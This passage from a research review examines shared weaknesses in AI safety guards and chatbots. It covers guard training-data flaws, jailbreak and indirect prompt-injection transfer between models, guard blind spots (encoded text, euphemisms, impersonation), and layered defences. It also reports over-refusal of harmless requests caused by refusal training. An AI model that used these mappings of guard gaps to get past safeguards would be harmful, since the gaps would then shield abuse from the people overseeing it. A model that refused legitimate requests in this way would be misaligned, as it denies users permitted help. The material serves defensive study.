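The flip rates are consistent with an effect of training data, but the guards also differ in base model and size. The small Llama Guard 3, for example, flipped almost three times as often as the large one. WildGuard is also the only guard tested that was trained on WildGuardMix itself. Testing others trained on it, such as GLiGuard, would be an easy way to find out whether guards pick up the flaw from the dataset.

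The comparison with Aegis 2.0 is also incomplete because Feng and colleagues give no matching label counts for it. Guards trained on it may do better because it contains more refusals labeled harmful, because its safe responses are more varied, or for some unrelated reason.

Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher flip rate than GuardReasoner 8B, but outsiders cannot check whether Llama Guard's training data has the same imbalance. If Meta generated refusals with a language model, as it did for the first Llama Guard, and reviewers labeled nearly all of them safe, the data would have a similar imbalance even without containing any of WildGuardMix. The common cause would then be a way of making datasets, and a developer could repeat the mistake with entirely private data.

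General-purpose models have a similar weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 of them to judge which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. Nine models clearly favored the apologetic version, most of all GPT-4 Turbo, which chose it 97 percentage points more often than the other. Cohere's Command R favored the version without an apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral.

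When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. None of the 11 judge models was a dedicated guard model, so a model can learn to associate apologies with safety without training on a guard dataset, possibly from ordinary refusal training.

A team could settle much of this by training two guards from the same base model, one on WildGuardMix as published and the other on a copy of equal size in which some harmful responses also contain refusals. If only the first guard had the flaw, the imbalance in the data would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with other base models would show how much the choice of base model matters. The team could also check whether guards trained on the same data flip on the same responses, which can't be determined from average flip rates.

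OpenAI has used this kind of design for chatbots. Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with the company's newer method by training two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. Existing comparisons of guards are less controlled. *TRACE* compares Qwen3Guard 8B with YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which have the same base model, and finds that YuFeng-XGuard judges responses more accurately. YuFeng-XGuard had more than twice as many training examples, but they also came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of examples or their content made the difference.

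### The same safety data on different base models

The closest experiment retrained chatbots rather than guards. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small base models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They made two chatbots from each base model using the same safety training, which included WildGuardMix, but with the examples in a different order. They then collected 20 responses from each of the 150 chatbots to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each chatbot failed to refuse each prompt.

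Models given identical safety training still differed in their blind spots, but much less when they shared a base model. The correlation between two models' blind spots was 0.984 when they were trained from the same base model, 0.811 when their base models came from separate training runs on the same pretraining data, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed.

Even 0.779 is a high correlation, and the shared safety data may explain part of it. But nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, which would produce a positive correlation whatever safety data they were trained on. Chang and colleagues also retrained three of the base models on other public safety data, including BeaverTails and part of HH-RLHF. The advantage of sharing a base model was almost the same (0.178 compared with 0.175). This suggests that the base model's influence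 does not depend on one safety dataset, but these comparisons do not measure how much a shared safety dataset adds to the correlation.

If guards behave the same way, a bank that replaces Llama Guard 3 with another guard built on Llama 3.1 may gain less than one that switches to a guard built on a different base model. This is uncertain because the largest models in the experiment had only 1 billion parameters, and refusing a request is a different task from classifying one.

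Chang and colleagues' experiment also depended on a shared guard, WildGuard, to decide whether each response was a refusal. The average failure rate was 52.8% using WildGuard's labels and 27.8% after they corrected for its errors with human labels. The advantage of sharing a base model remained when people labeled the responses of four models, so WildGuard's errors did not create it.

### Categories that guards handle badly

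A dataset can also create a blind spot by leaving something out. *Poly-Guard* collected more than 150 safety policies, extracted over 400 risk categories from them, and used language models to write more than 100,000 safe and unsafe test items. On the items based on Instagram's rules, the 19 guards had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Identity misrepresentation is close to the request at the bank for help opening an account under someone else's name.

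The researchers take the difference as a sign that some risks were underrepresented in the guards' development. But they did not count the examples in each guard's training data, and the difference could have other causes. Impersonation may be harder to recognize than a slur, or it may not be on a guard's list of forbidden content.

Category averages alone cannot show that all guards have the same blind spot, because they can also hide large differences between guards. On *Poly-Guard*'s finance items, the smaller of IBM's two Granite Guardian models scored 0.904, while three other guards scored zero. A bank that knew this could choose a guard without that weakness.

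Developers can also reduce such gaps over time. Llama Guard's score for misinformation on Instagram rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth, and its average over 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. Its hate speech score peaked at 0.777 in the third version and then fell to 0.734, so broader coverage may have slightly reduced accuracy on a familiar risk. Meta changed the base model as well as the training data between versions, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

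### Text that guards have probably never seen

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, links a missing kind of example to a particular dataset. Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guardrail models and two setups of the general-purpose model Mistral 7B, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts that they altered in various ways.

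Encoding the prompts caused more consistent failures than any other simple alteration. Twelve of the 15 systems missed all 100 harmful prompts in at least one of three encodings. The other three were not much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, since in two of the encodings they also flagged at least 94% of the harmless prompts. Bassani and Sanchez point out that most available guards were trained on data derived from HH-RLHF, so their safety training probably included no encoded text.

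Shared training data is a plausible common cause, but this was inferred from where the data came from and not tested. Mistral 7B, which is not a guard model, also missed every harmful prompt in two of the encodings. Models of this size may simply be poor at reading encoded text, in which case new safety examples might not be enough.

The systems differed more on indirect wording, such as euphemisms. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of the harmful prompts rewritten this way, while the four Granite Guardian models missed between 3% and 9%. The Granite models also caught nearly all harmful prompts with misspelled keywords, but one of them flagged up to 62% of harmless prompts with the same kind of misspelling.

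### What a refusal dataset teaches

Developers have also trained chatbots directly on HH-RLHF. To build its "harmless" part, people tried to get harmful responses from a model, compared two replies, and marked the more harmful one. Developers then train a model to prefer the other. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of these preferred replies. The model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

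The researchers tested what models learn from this data by training three older base models that had little or no prior safety training. They trained each one on the helpful part alone, the full dataset, or a version without prompts that mention any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows the share of harmful and harmless prompts that each model then refused.

| Base model | Helpful part only (harmful / harmless) | Full dataset (harmful / harmless) | Identity terms removed (harmful / harmless) |
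|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 61.2% / 33.7% | 49.2% / 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% / 0.1% | 44.2% / 16.0% | 39.3% / 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% / 0.1% | 62.5% / 26.0% | 59.3% / 21.4% |

This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of finished guards, because the researchers changed the data while keeping each base model and the training method the same. All three models learned to refuse harmful prompts but also began to refuse harmless ones. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset than in the helpful part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part. Removing prompts with identity terms from the dataset reduced refusals for almost every group.

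Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases such as an apology, so their counts include replies in which a model apologized because it had not understood the question. Only one person sorted each preferred reply, and a second might have sorted some differently.

A guard that reuses only the dataset's prompts, as the first Llama Guard did, does not learn these preferences. It would still inherit the topics people chose when they tried to provoke a model. These were mostly racist language, crime, sex, drugs and violence, with some pranks and irrelevant questions.

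### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests even when every training example is correct. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts too, such as a polite opening or an everyday task. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse those parts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening one legally.

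A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before refusal training and 71% afterward, even though the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. The rate fell to 45% when the team rewrote the requests to be much less like the originals. A hospital's chatbot trained to refuse requests to forge prescriptions might therefore also refuse to explain how to renew one.

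Training on the same refusal data caused over-refusal in models from two families. The Llama model's refusal rate on the harmless requests in one benchmark rose from 10% to 96%, and a Qwen model's rose from 6% to 90%. At rates that high, the two models must have refused most of the same requests. This is fairly direct evidence that shared data can cause shared errors, although any two models trained to refuse almost everything would overlap, whatever phrases they had learned.

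Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing about 22,000 general examples of helpful answers with 248 made from the harmless versions of the harmful requests. Refusals on the same benchmark fell to 56% for Llama and 75% for Qwen, still far above their starting points. Llama's refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. The change also made the models somewhat less safe. On one test, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Anyone who publishes a refusal dataset could include matching harmless examples, so that other developers would not each have to discover the same mistaken refusals.

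## Whether attacks on one model work on others

If a hospital's chatbot and a bank's have the same weakness, a jailbreak that works on one should often work on the other. Researchers can test this directly, even if they don't know which data or components the two systems share. Text attacks often carry over between models from different companies, especially from well-protected models to weaker ones, but manipulated images rarely do. It is much harder to tell whether shared safety tools are the reason text attacks carry over.

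### Reading a transfer matrix

To measure transfer, researchers collect attacks that worked on one model (the source) and try them on another (the target). The transfer rate is the share that also work on the target. FAR.AI's leaderboard did not measure this rate, because it ran one fixed set of attacks on every model.

With several models, the rates form a transfer matrix, which has a row for each source and a column for each target. High rates along a row mean that attacks found on that source often work on other models, while high rates down a column mean that the target is vulnerable to attacks found on other models.

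The transfer rate usually depends on the direction. Suppose someone tries 1,000 attacks on both the hospital's and the bank's chatbots. 40 work on the hospital's, 400 work on the bank's, and 30 work on both. The transfer rate from the hospital to the bank is 75% (30 of 40), but from the bank to the hospital it is 7.5% (30 of 400).

Both models failed on 30 attacks, which is evidence of a shared weakness because independent failures would give only 16. The tenfold gap between the rates is not evidence of one, because independent failures would also produce it, with rates of 40% and 4%. A high transfer rate to a weak model therefore means little unless we know how often other attacks break that model.

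### From open models to commercial ones

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on small open models and tried them on commercial models whose weights they could not see. Success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers suggested that this might be why the GPT models were so vulnerable to the attacks. If so, the attacks transferred because of ordinary conversation data rather than a shared safety tool.

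Companies have long since replaced those models, but attacks still carry over. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters also worked on models from other companies, with average success rates of 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% for GPT-4.1, 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41.2% for a small Llama model and 43.9% for a small Gemma model.

In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, the attack that transferred best had an average transfer rate of about 43%. Several attacks worked more often on the target model than on the source model, which can happen when the target has weaker protection.

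### Two public competitions

The largest transfer matrices, which show how often attacks that work on one model also work on others, come from competitions run by Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents running on 22 models break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

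The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and used them to test 19 models. Attacks that had worked on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were especially likely to work on other models, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were especially vulnerable to transferred attacks. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The organizers saw this as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and warned that AI systems could fail in correlated ways.

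*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. Such attacks had succeeded 27.1% of the time in the earlier competition, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. In most settings of the later competition, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also hid the attack from its user.

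The competition drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 settings. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. Three of the 13 could not process images and got a slightly smaller set, as did one of the two added models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives some rows of the matrix.

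| Model on which the attacks had worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks do not always work twice, even on the same model. An attack that had broken Opus was about as likely to work on another company's model as on Opus again. There were only 44 such attacks, so a success rate of 50% for them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

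However, many attacks did not carry over. The team published 95 that had worked on Qwen's model but on none of the closed models.

### Strong attacks and borrowed ideas

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models often use simpler strategies. Part of the asymmetry in transfer rates would exist even if the models' failures were independent, because Opus rarely fails and Qwen's model often does.

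But independent failures cannot explain the whole matrix. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of all attacks, but on at least 44% of those that had succeeded against Opus. The attacks that work across companies may exploit a weakness that the models share, or they may be stronger attacks in general, just as some test items are hard for every model.

The matrix may also overstate how well attacks transfer because, as Dziemian and colleagues warn, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Someone who practiced on easy models before turning to Opus would have brought attacks that already worked elsewhere. The organizers hid the models' names, but participants could still reuse ideas.

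Participants reused attacks, and the researchers found five groups of nearly identical ones that worked in several settings. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 settings and against nine models. In four of the five groups, a single participant had written every attack. The 2,679 attacks therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

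Reuse during the competition is a weaker explanation for the results on Gemini 3 Pro, because participants could not adapt attacks there to a model that was not included. But they had attacked its predecessor, and the two models may share weaknesses.

Newer models have replaced most of the models in both competitions. Gray Swan has kept running the indirect injection contest, with rounds as recent as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

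### Similar models fall for the same attacks

Using a fixed set of attacks avoids the problem of contest participants borrowing each other's ideas. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs. It tested these on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every input ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help the answer gave.

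The researchers measured an attack's strength on the source model by averaging the ten scores. They counted the attack as a success on the target model if the highest of the ten scores was at least 0.5. They could then check whether attacks that were strong on one model tended to succeed on another.

The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. A language model internally represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as related have similar lists. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 nearest others in each model. They then scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of prompt-neighbor pairs found in both models by the number found in at least one. Because the prompts were harmless, the score did not depend directly on how the models refuse requests.

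The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers calculated how likely an attack that succeeded on the target was to have been stronger on the source than an attack that failed on the target. A result of 50% would mean that an attack's strength on the source did not help predict its success on the target. They averaged the two directions, so their results do not show the asymmetry seen in the competitions.

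An attack's strength on the source model was a good predictor of whether it transferred to the target model for every pair of highly similar models. Among less similar pairs, it sometimes predicted transfer well and sometimes poorly. The relationship with similarity was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When the researchers made two models more similar, transfer between them also rose.

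This supports the view that models fail alike for reasons more fundamental than their safety tools. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because models from the same family tend to be similar and may also share refusal training.

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on safeguards trained into a model. They recommend external classifiers, which developers can inspect and update separately. These classifiers would not prevent common failures if the hospital and the bank installed the same one.

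Chang and colleagues gave many small models the same safety training and showed that jailbreaks can transfer at a high rate even between models with different blind spots. For each model, they selected the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on it. When tried on a model from a separate training run, those prompts worked 93% as often as on the original model if the pretraining data was the same, and 92% as often if it was different.

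The single best attack changed more between models. The researchers compared 91 attack templates, each used with many harmful requests. The same template was best for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. An attacker who switched models would often no longer have the best attack, but would usually still have a good one.

### Images that did not carry over

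By contrast, attacks on systems that read images rarely worked on other models in one study. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* tested four guards that check images and text together, using harmless photographs altered so that a guard would flag them as unsafe. The altered images caused false alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three.

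Two of the guards, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, come from the same research project, but even between them the attack's transfer rate was below 4%. They probably learned from the same safety examples. If so, sharing those examples was not enough to make this attack transfer.

These results favor using different safeguards at different organizations. If the hospital used Llama Guard 3 Vision and the bank used LLaVA-Guard, only about 1% of the images made to trigger false alarms at the hospital would also trigger them at the bank. The test does not show whether the bank would gain as much protection against harmful text requests or harmful images that a guard wrongly passes.

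The researchers attribute the low rates to the guards' different vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers. This explanation seems incomplete given an earlier study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, in which Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models that take both images and text. Every image jailbreak they made worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or language model.

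The researchers found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. In one test, the models had started from the same components and differed only in some of their later training data. The images raised a score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. The researchers stress that their failure to find transferable attacks doesn't show that none exist. Their images worked differently from those in the guard study, so a shared encoder might still help attacks transfer between guards.

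*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why text and image attacks differ in how well they work on other models. It describes two imaginary networks that always give the same output for the same input but represent that input differently inside. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, so an attack on one network works on the other. An attack that directly changes the first network's internal numbers may have almost no effect when the same change is made to the second, because its numbers are arranged differently.

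In their simplest case, the second network's internal numbers are a random rotation of the first's. The best internal attack on the first network then has, on average, this fraction of its effect on the second, ignoring whether it pushes in the right direction:

average relative effect ≈ √(2 / (πH))

H is the number of internal dimensions. When H is 4,096, the effect is about 1.2% of the original, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

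Gupta and colleagues argue that for many models, an image acts more like a change to the model's internal representations than like ordinary input. They found that image attacks could carry over from one model to another when the two models' internal representations were closely aligned. The success rate of a single text attack on the same kind of model ranged from 0% to 100% across 14 other models, with some sign that it was higher when the models shared a language model.

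### An experiment to find the cause

When attacks carry over more often than chance would predict, the models have something in common. The cause could be refusal training on the same examples, similar pretraining, training on answers from the same older model, or the way developers teach models to follow instructions. The competition results are not enough to separate these causes, because the models differed in all of them at once and their developers do not publish full details. Neither competition tested guard models separately.

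An experiment with two base models and two safety datasets could. The base models should come from different developers, and the datasets should have no examples or sources in common. Training each base model on each dataset gives four chatbots:

| | Safety dataset 1 | Safety dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | Chatbot A1 | Chatbot A2 |
| Base model B | Chatbot B1 | Chatbot B2 |

Researchers would find attacks that work on A1 and try them on the other three models. B2 shares neither its base model nor its safety data with A1, so the success rate on B2 shows how often the attacks transfer when neither is shared. If the rate is higher on B1, which shares only A1's safety data, the shared data probably helps attacks transfer. If it is higher on A2 than on B2, the shared base model probably helps, since that is all A2 has in common with A1.

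The four chatbots would not be equally robust, so the researchers would need to use each one in turn as the source of attacks and compare every transfer rate with how often the target fails on attacks in general. They would also need several base models of each type, since even repeated runs of the same pretraining produce models that fail on somewhat different inputs.

Chang and colleagues could run a smaller version of this test by comparing the models they trained on one set of safety data with those trained on the other. Researchers could test guard models the same way, by running the harmful requests that one guard missed through the others.

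### A small model that screens prompts for a large one

Defenders can also use transfer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a safeguard that first tries each prompt on a very small language model. If a jailbreak written for a large model also affects the small one, the small model's answers may reveal the attack before the prompt reaches the large model.

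The small model, called a draft model, writes 20 short answers that the user never sees. Llama Guard 2 then checks each answer together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the answers (at least four), the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model.

The system can block a jailbreak even if it works on the small model only some of the time. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of being flagged, the system blocks the prompt about 59% of the time. At a 40% chance, that rises to about 98%. If each draft from a harmless prompt has a 1% chance of being flagged, the system blocks that prompt about 0.004% of the time. In practice the drafts are not fully independent, so the real difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts would be smaller.

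Cai and colleagues tested the method with jailbreaks written for three large models, using draft models of 125 million and 135 million parameters. Compared with Llama Guard 2 checking only the prompt, the smaller draft model reduced missed jailbreaks by 57% for one of the two types of attack and 7.7% for the other, an average of 32.4%.

The method also missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when it checked the large model's full answer, though this result varied widely between attacks and models. The method blocked jailbreaks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer and then checking it took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

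Accuracy on harmless prompts was 98%, the same as when Llama Guard 2 checked only the prompt. Those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge questions, so the test did not measure how often the system would block a patient's legitimate question about a controlled drug.

The safeguard still depends on a shared guard, Llama Guard 2, to judge every draft. If Llama Guard 2 does not recognize a kind of harm, it can make the same mistake on all 20 drafts. The request for a forged prescription in transliterated Telugu might also get through, because such a small draft model probably could not understand it and would write nonsense that no guard would flag.

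An attacker who knew about the system could look for prompts that affect the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into tokens differently. The competition results also suggest that a weak draft model is a reasonable choice, since attacks that work on strong models usually work on weaker ones too. But the method works only while the same attacks succeed against both models, so a developer who made the large model less like others could also make attacks on it harder to detect with the draft model.

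## Whether stacking different safeguards prevents joint failure

Developers increasingly put several safeguards around one model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this as a way to limit the effect of any single failure. The benefit depends on how often a request that gets past one safeguard also gets past the next. That may happen often if the safeguards share training data or a base model, or if the same requests are hard for all of them to detect.

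### Two safeguards on one request

Suppose two safeguards check the same request, and it gets through only if both miss it. The first misses a share p₁ of harmful requests, the second misses a share p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a request is:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%.

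| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the joint failure rate only if the correlation r is 0. When r is 0.5, the joint failure rate is more than five times that product, but the second safeguard still blocks 45% of what the first lets through.

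Two safeguards can do better than fail independently. If the second caught everything that the first missed, no request would get past both, and the correlation between their failures would be about −0.11.

### Shared and opposite weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the theory of shared difficulty to intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a computer network. Each detector misses some attacks more often than others. Even if two detectors miss any particular attack independently, the result over all attacks is:

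chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two detectors' miss rates rise and fall together across attacks. It is positive if both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks that the other misses.

Suppose half of the harmful requests to the hospital's chatbot are in English and half are in transliterated Telugu, and the hospital can choose from three guards.

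| Guard | Misses in English | Misses in Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| C | 18% | 2% | 10% |

1.64% of requests get past both A and B, while only 0.36% get past both A and C. All three safeguards have the same average miss rate, so a hospital that compared averages could not tell that A works better with C than with B. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini wanted testers to report results for each type of attack.

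Keeping two development teams apart would probably not produce guards like A and C. According to Littlewood and Strigini, separate teams can at best achieve independent failures, because both face the same hard inputs. Requiring the teams to use different methods can in theory do better than independence.

Attackers complicate the theory because they choose what to send. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the owner of a system still doesn't know which attack will come next, so reasoning with probabilities makes sense. Alotaibi and Ahmed object that the probabilities change when an attacker looks for what the safeguards have in common. In the example, an attacker who sends only Telugu requests raises the joint failure rate of A and B from 1.64% to 3.24%. The same attacker gains nothing against A and C, which jointly miss 0.36% of requests in either language.

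### Seven safeguards around two models

People often recommend layers on the assumption that safeguards that work differently also fail differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this in August 2026, and distinguished three questions:

- Are the same harmful behaviors reachable past each safeguard, if the attacker can prepare a new prompt for each one?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- What gets past the assembled stack when an attacker works on it directly?

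A forger might get past two safeguards with two different prompts, even though each safeguard would have caught the prompt that beat the other. The formula for joint failure applies only when both safeguards see the same prompt.

The researchers tested seven safeguards on two open models from 2023, Vicuna and a version of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters. They chose Vicuna as the main model because it has weak protection of its own, and they could study joint failure only if the safeguards sometimes failed. For each safeguard, they ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out 100 harmful behaviors. The search took the safeguard into account, and they ran it three times from different random starting points. A separate language model graded the answers.

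The table gives the results on Vicuna for this search and a different one. The last column covers 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, first search | Attack success, second search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
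| Token check | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal signals at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads them at a middle stage | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Answers four altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
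| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

### Two runs with no safeguard

Different safeguards tended to let through the same behaviors, but repeated runs with no safeguard were similarly correlated. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard, the correlation between the behaviors that got past each one ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The difficulty of the behaviors could produce such correlations by itself, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times on Vicuna with no safeguard. The results of any two runs correlated at 0.620 on average, and this level served as the null model.

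No pair was distinguishable from the 0.620 average. Five pairs exceeded it by at most 0.026, less than the differences of up to 0.094 among the three comparisons behind that average. Item difficulty explained much of the correlation. Adjusting for how often each behavior had succeeded with no safeguard reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

This doesn't prove that the safeguards fail independently, because 0.62 is far above 0. It is also weak evidence about safeguards that work, because five of the six safeguards in these pairs made no measurable difference to the first search. Attacking a model with such a safeguard is much like attacking one without it, so a correlation near 0.62 is expected. The ten pairs among those five averaged 0.614. The perturbation vote, which did reduce attack success, had a lower average correlation with the other five,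 0.53.

The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low figures are not evidence of diversity either, because two safeguards with very different failure rates cannot have a high correlation. The guard failed on 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter on 72%, so the highest possible correlation between them is about 0.11, which matches the measured value. Nearly every behavior that got past the guard must therefore also have got past the filter.

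### The same prompts through every safeguard

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from their searches through each safeguard and through unprotected Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures had a correlation of 1.

The two safeguards behind that result had each left Vicuna's answers unchanged. Without the unprotected model for comparison, the result would look like a severe common weakness in how they work. The token check blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard 786.

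A safeguard can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts in the same test, but hardly any of those would have succeeded without the probe. A company that counted blocked prompts would have greatly overestimated how much protection the probe added.

The researchers ran this test only once for each model, so they could not measure how much the correlations would vary between runs.

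### The assembled stack

The third question matters most to a company that uses the whole stack. To predict how often attacks on a stack would succeed, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the share of behaviors that had got past every safeguard in separate tests. They compared this prediction with the results of attacks on assembled stacks. All figures below are attack success rates on Vicuna.

| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
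|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

Six layers together did better than the best single layer, but by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. None of the four tested pairs did better than its stronger member. The search succeeded 2% of the time against all seven safeguards, compared with 74% against the unprotected model, but nearly all of that improvement came from the guard.

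Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but randomness in the search could explain much of it. Two searches on unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of behaviors, and at a correlation of 0.62 the formula implies that both succeed on only 67%. The formula also predicted 67% for the two probes, which blocked few prompts or none. This prediction was too low because it counted chance failures in one search as protection.

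Under either explanation, a company has to test the assembled stack of safeguards, because it cannot work out the stack's strength by combining separate tests of its parts.

### A guard that held against one search

The guard let through 19% of attempts by the second search, which used only about a thirtieth as many trials as the first. It had looked like the only safeguard worth keeping because it cut the first search's success rate from 74% to 3%. Across the three runs, 55 attempts succeeded against the guard only in the second search, and 6 only in the first.

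The second search succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard may have stopped few of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. The comparison could understate the guard's effect, because the researchers generally started searches against a safeguard from prompts already found against the model without one.

The refusal prompt showed the opposite pattern. It had no effect on the first search but cut the success of the second from 22% to 7%. A hospital that used both safeguards would have some protection against each search. This result is better evidence for using different safeguards than any of the correlations. A company that tested its safeguards with only one kind of attack would have missed it.

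### The cost in refused requests

Each extra safeguard that can block a request can also wrongly refuse a patient's legitimate question. If two safeguards each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, together they block between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Two safeguards whose mistakes don't overlap at all give the best protection against dangerous requests, but they also refuse the most legitimate questions.

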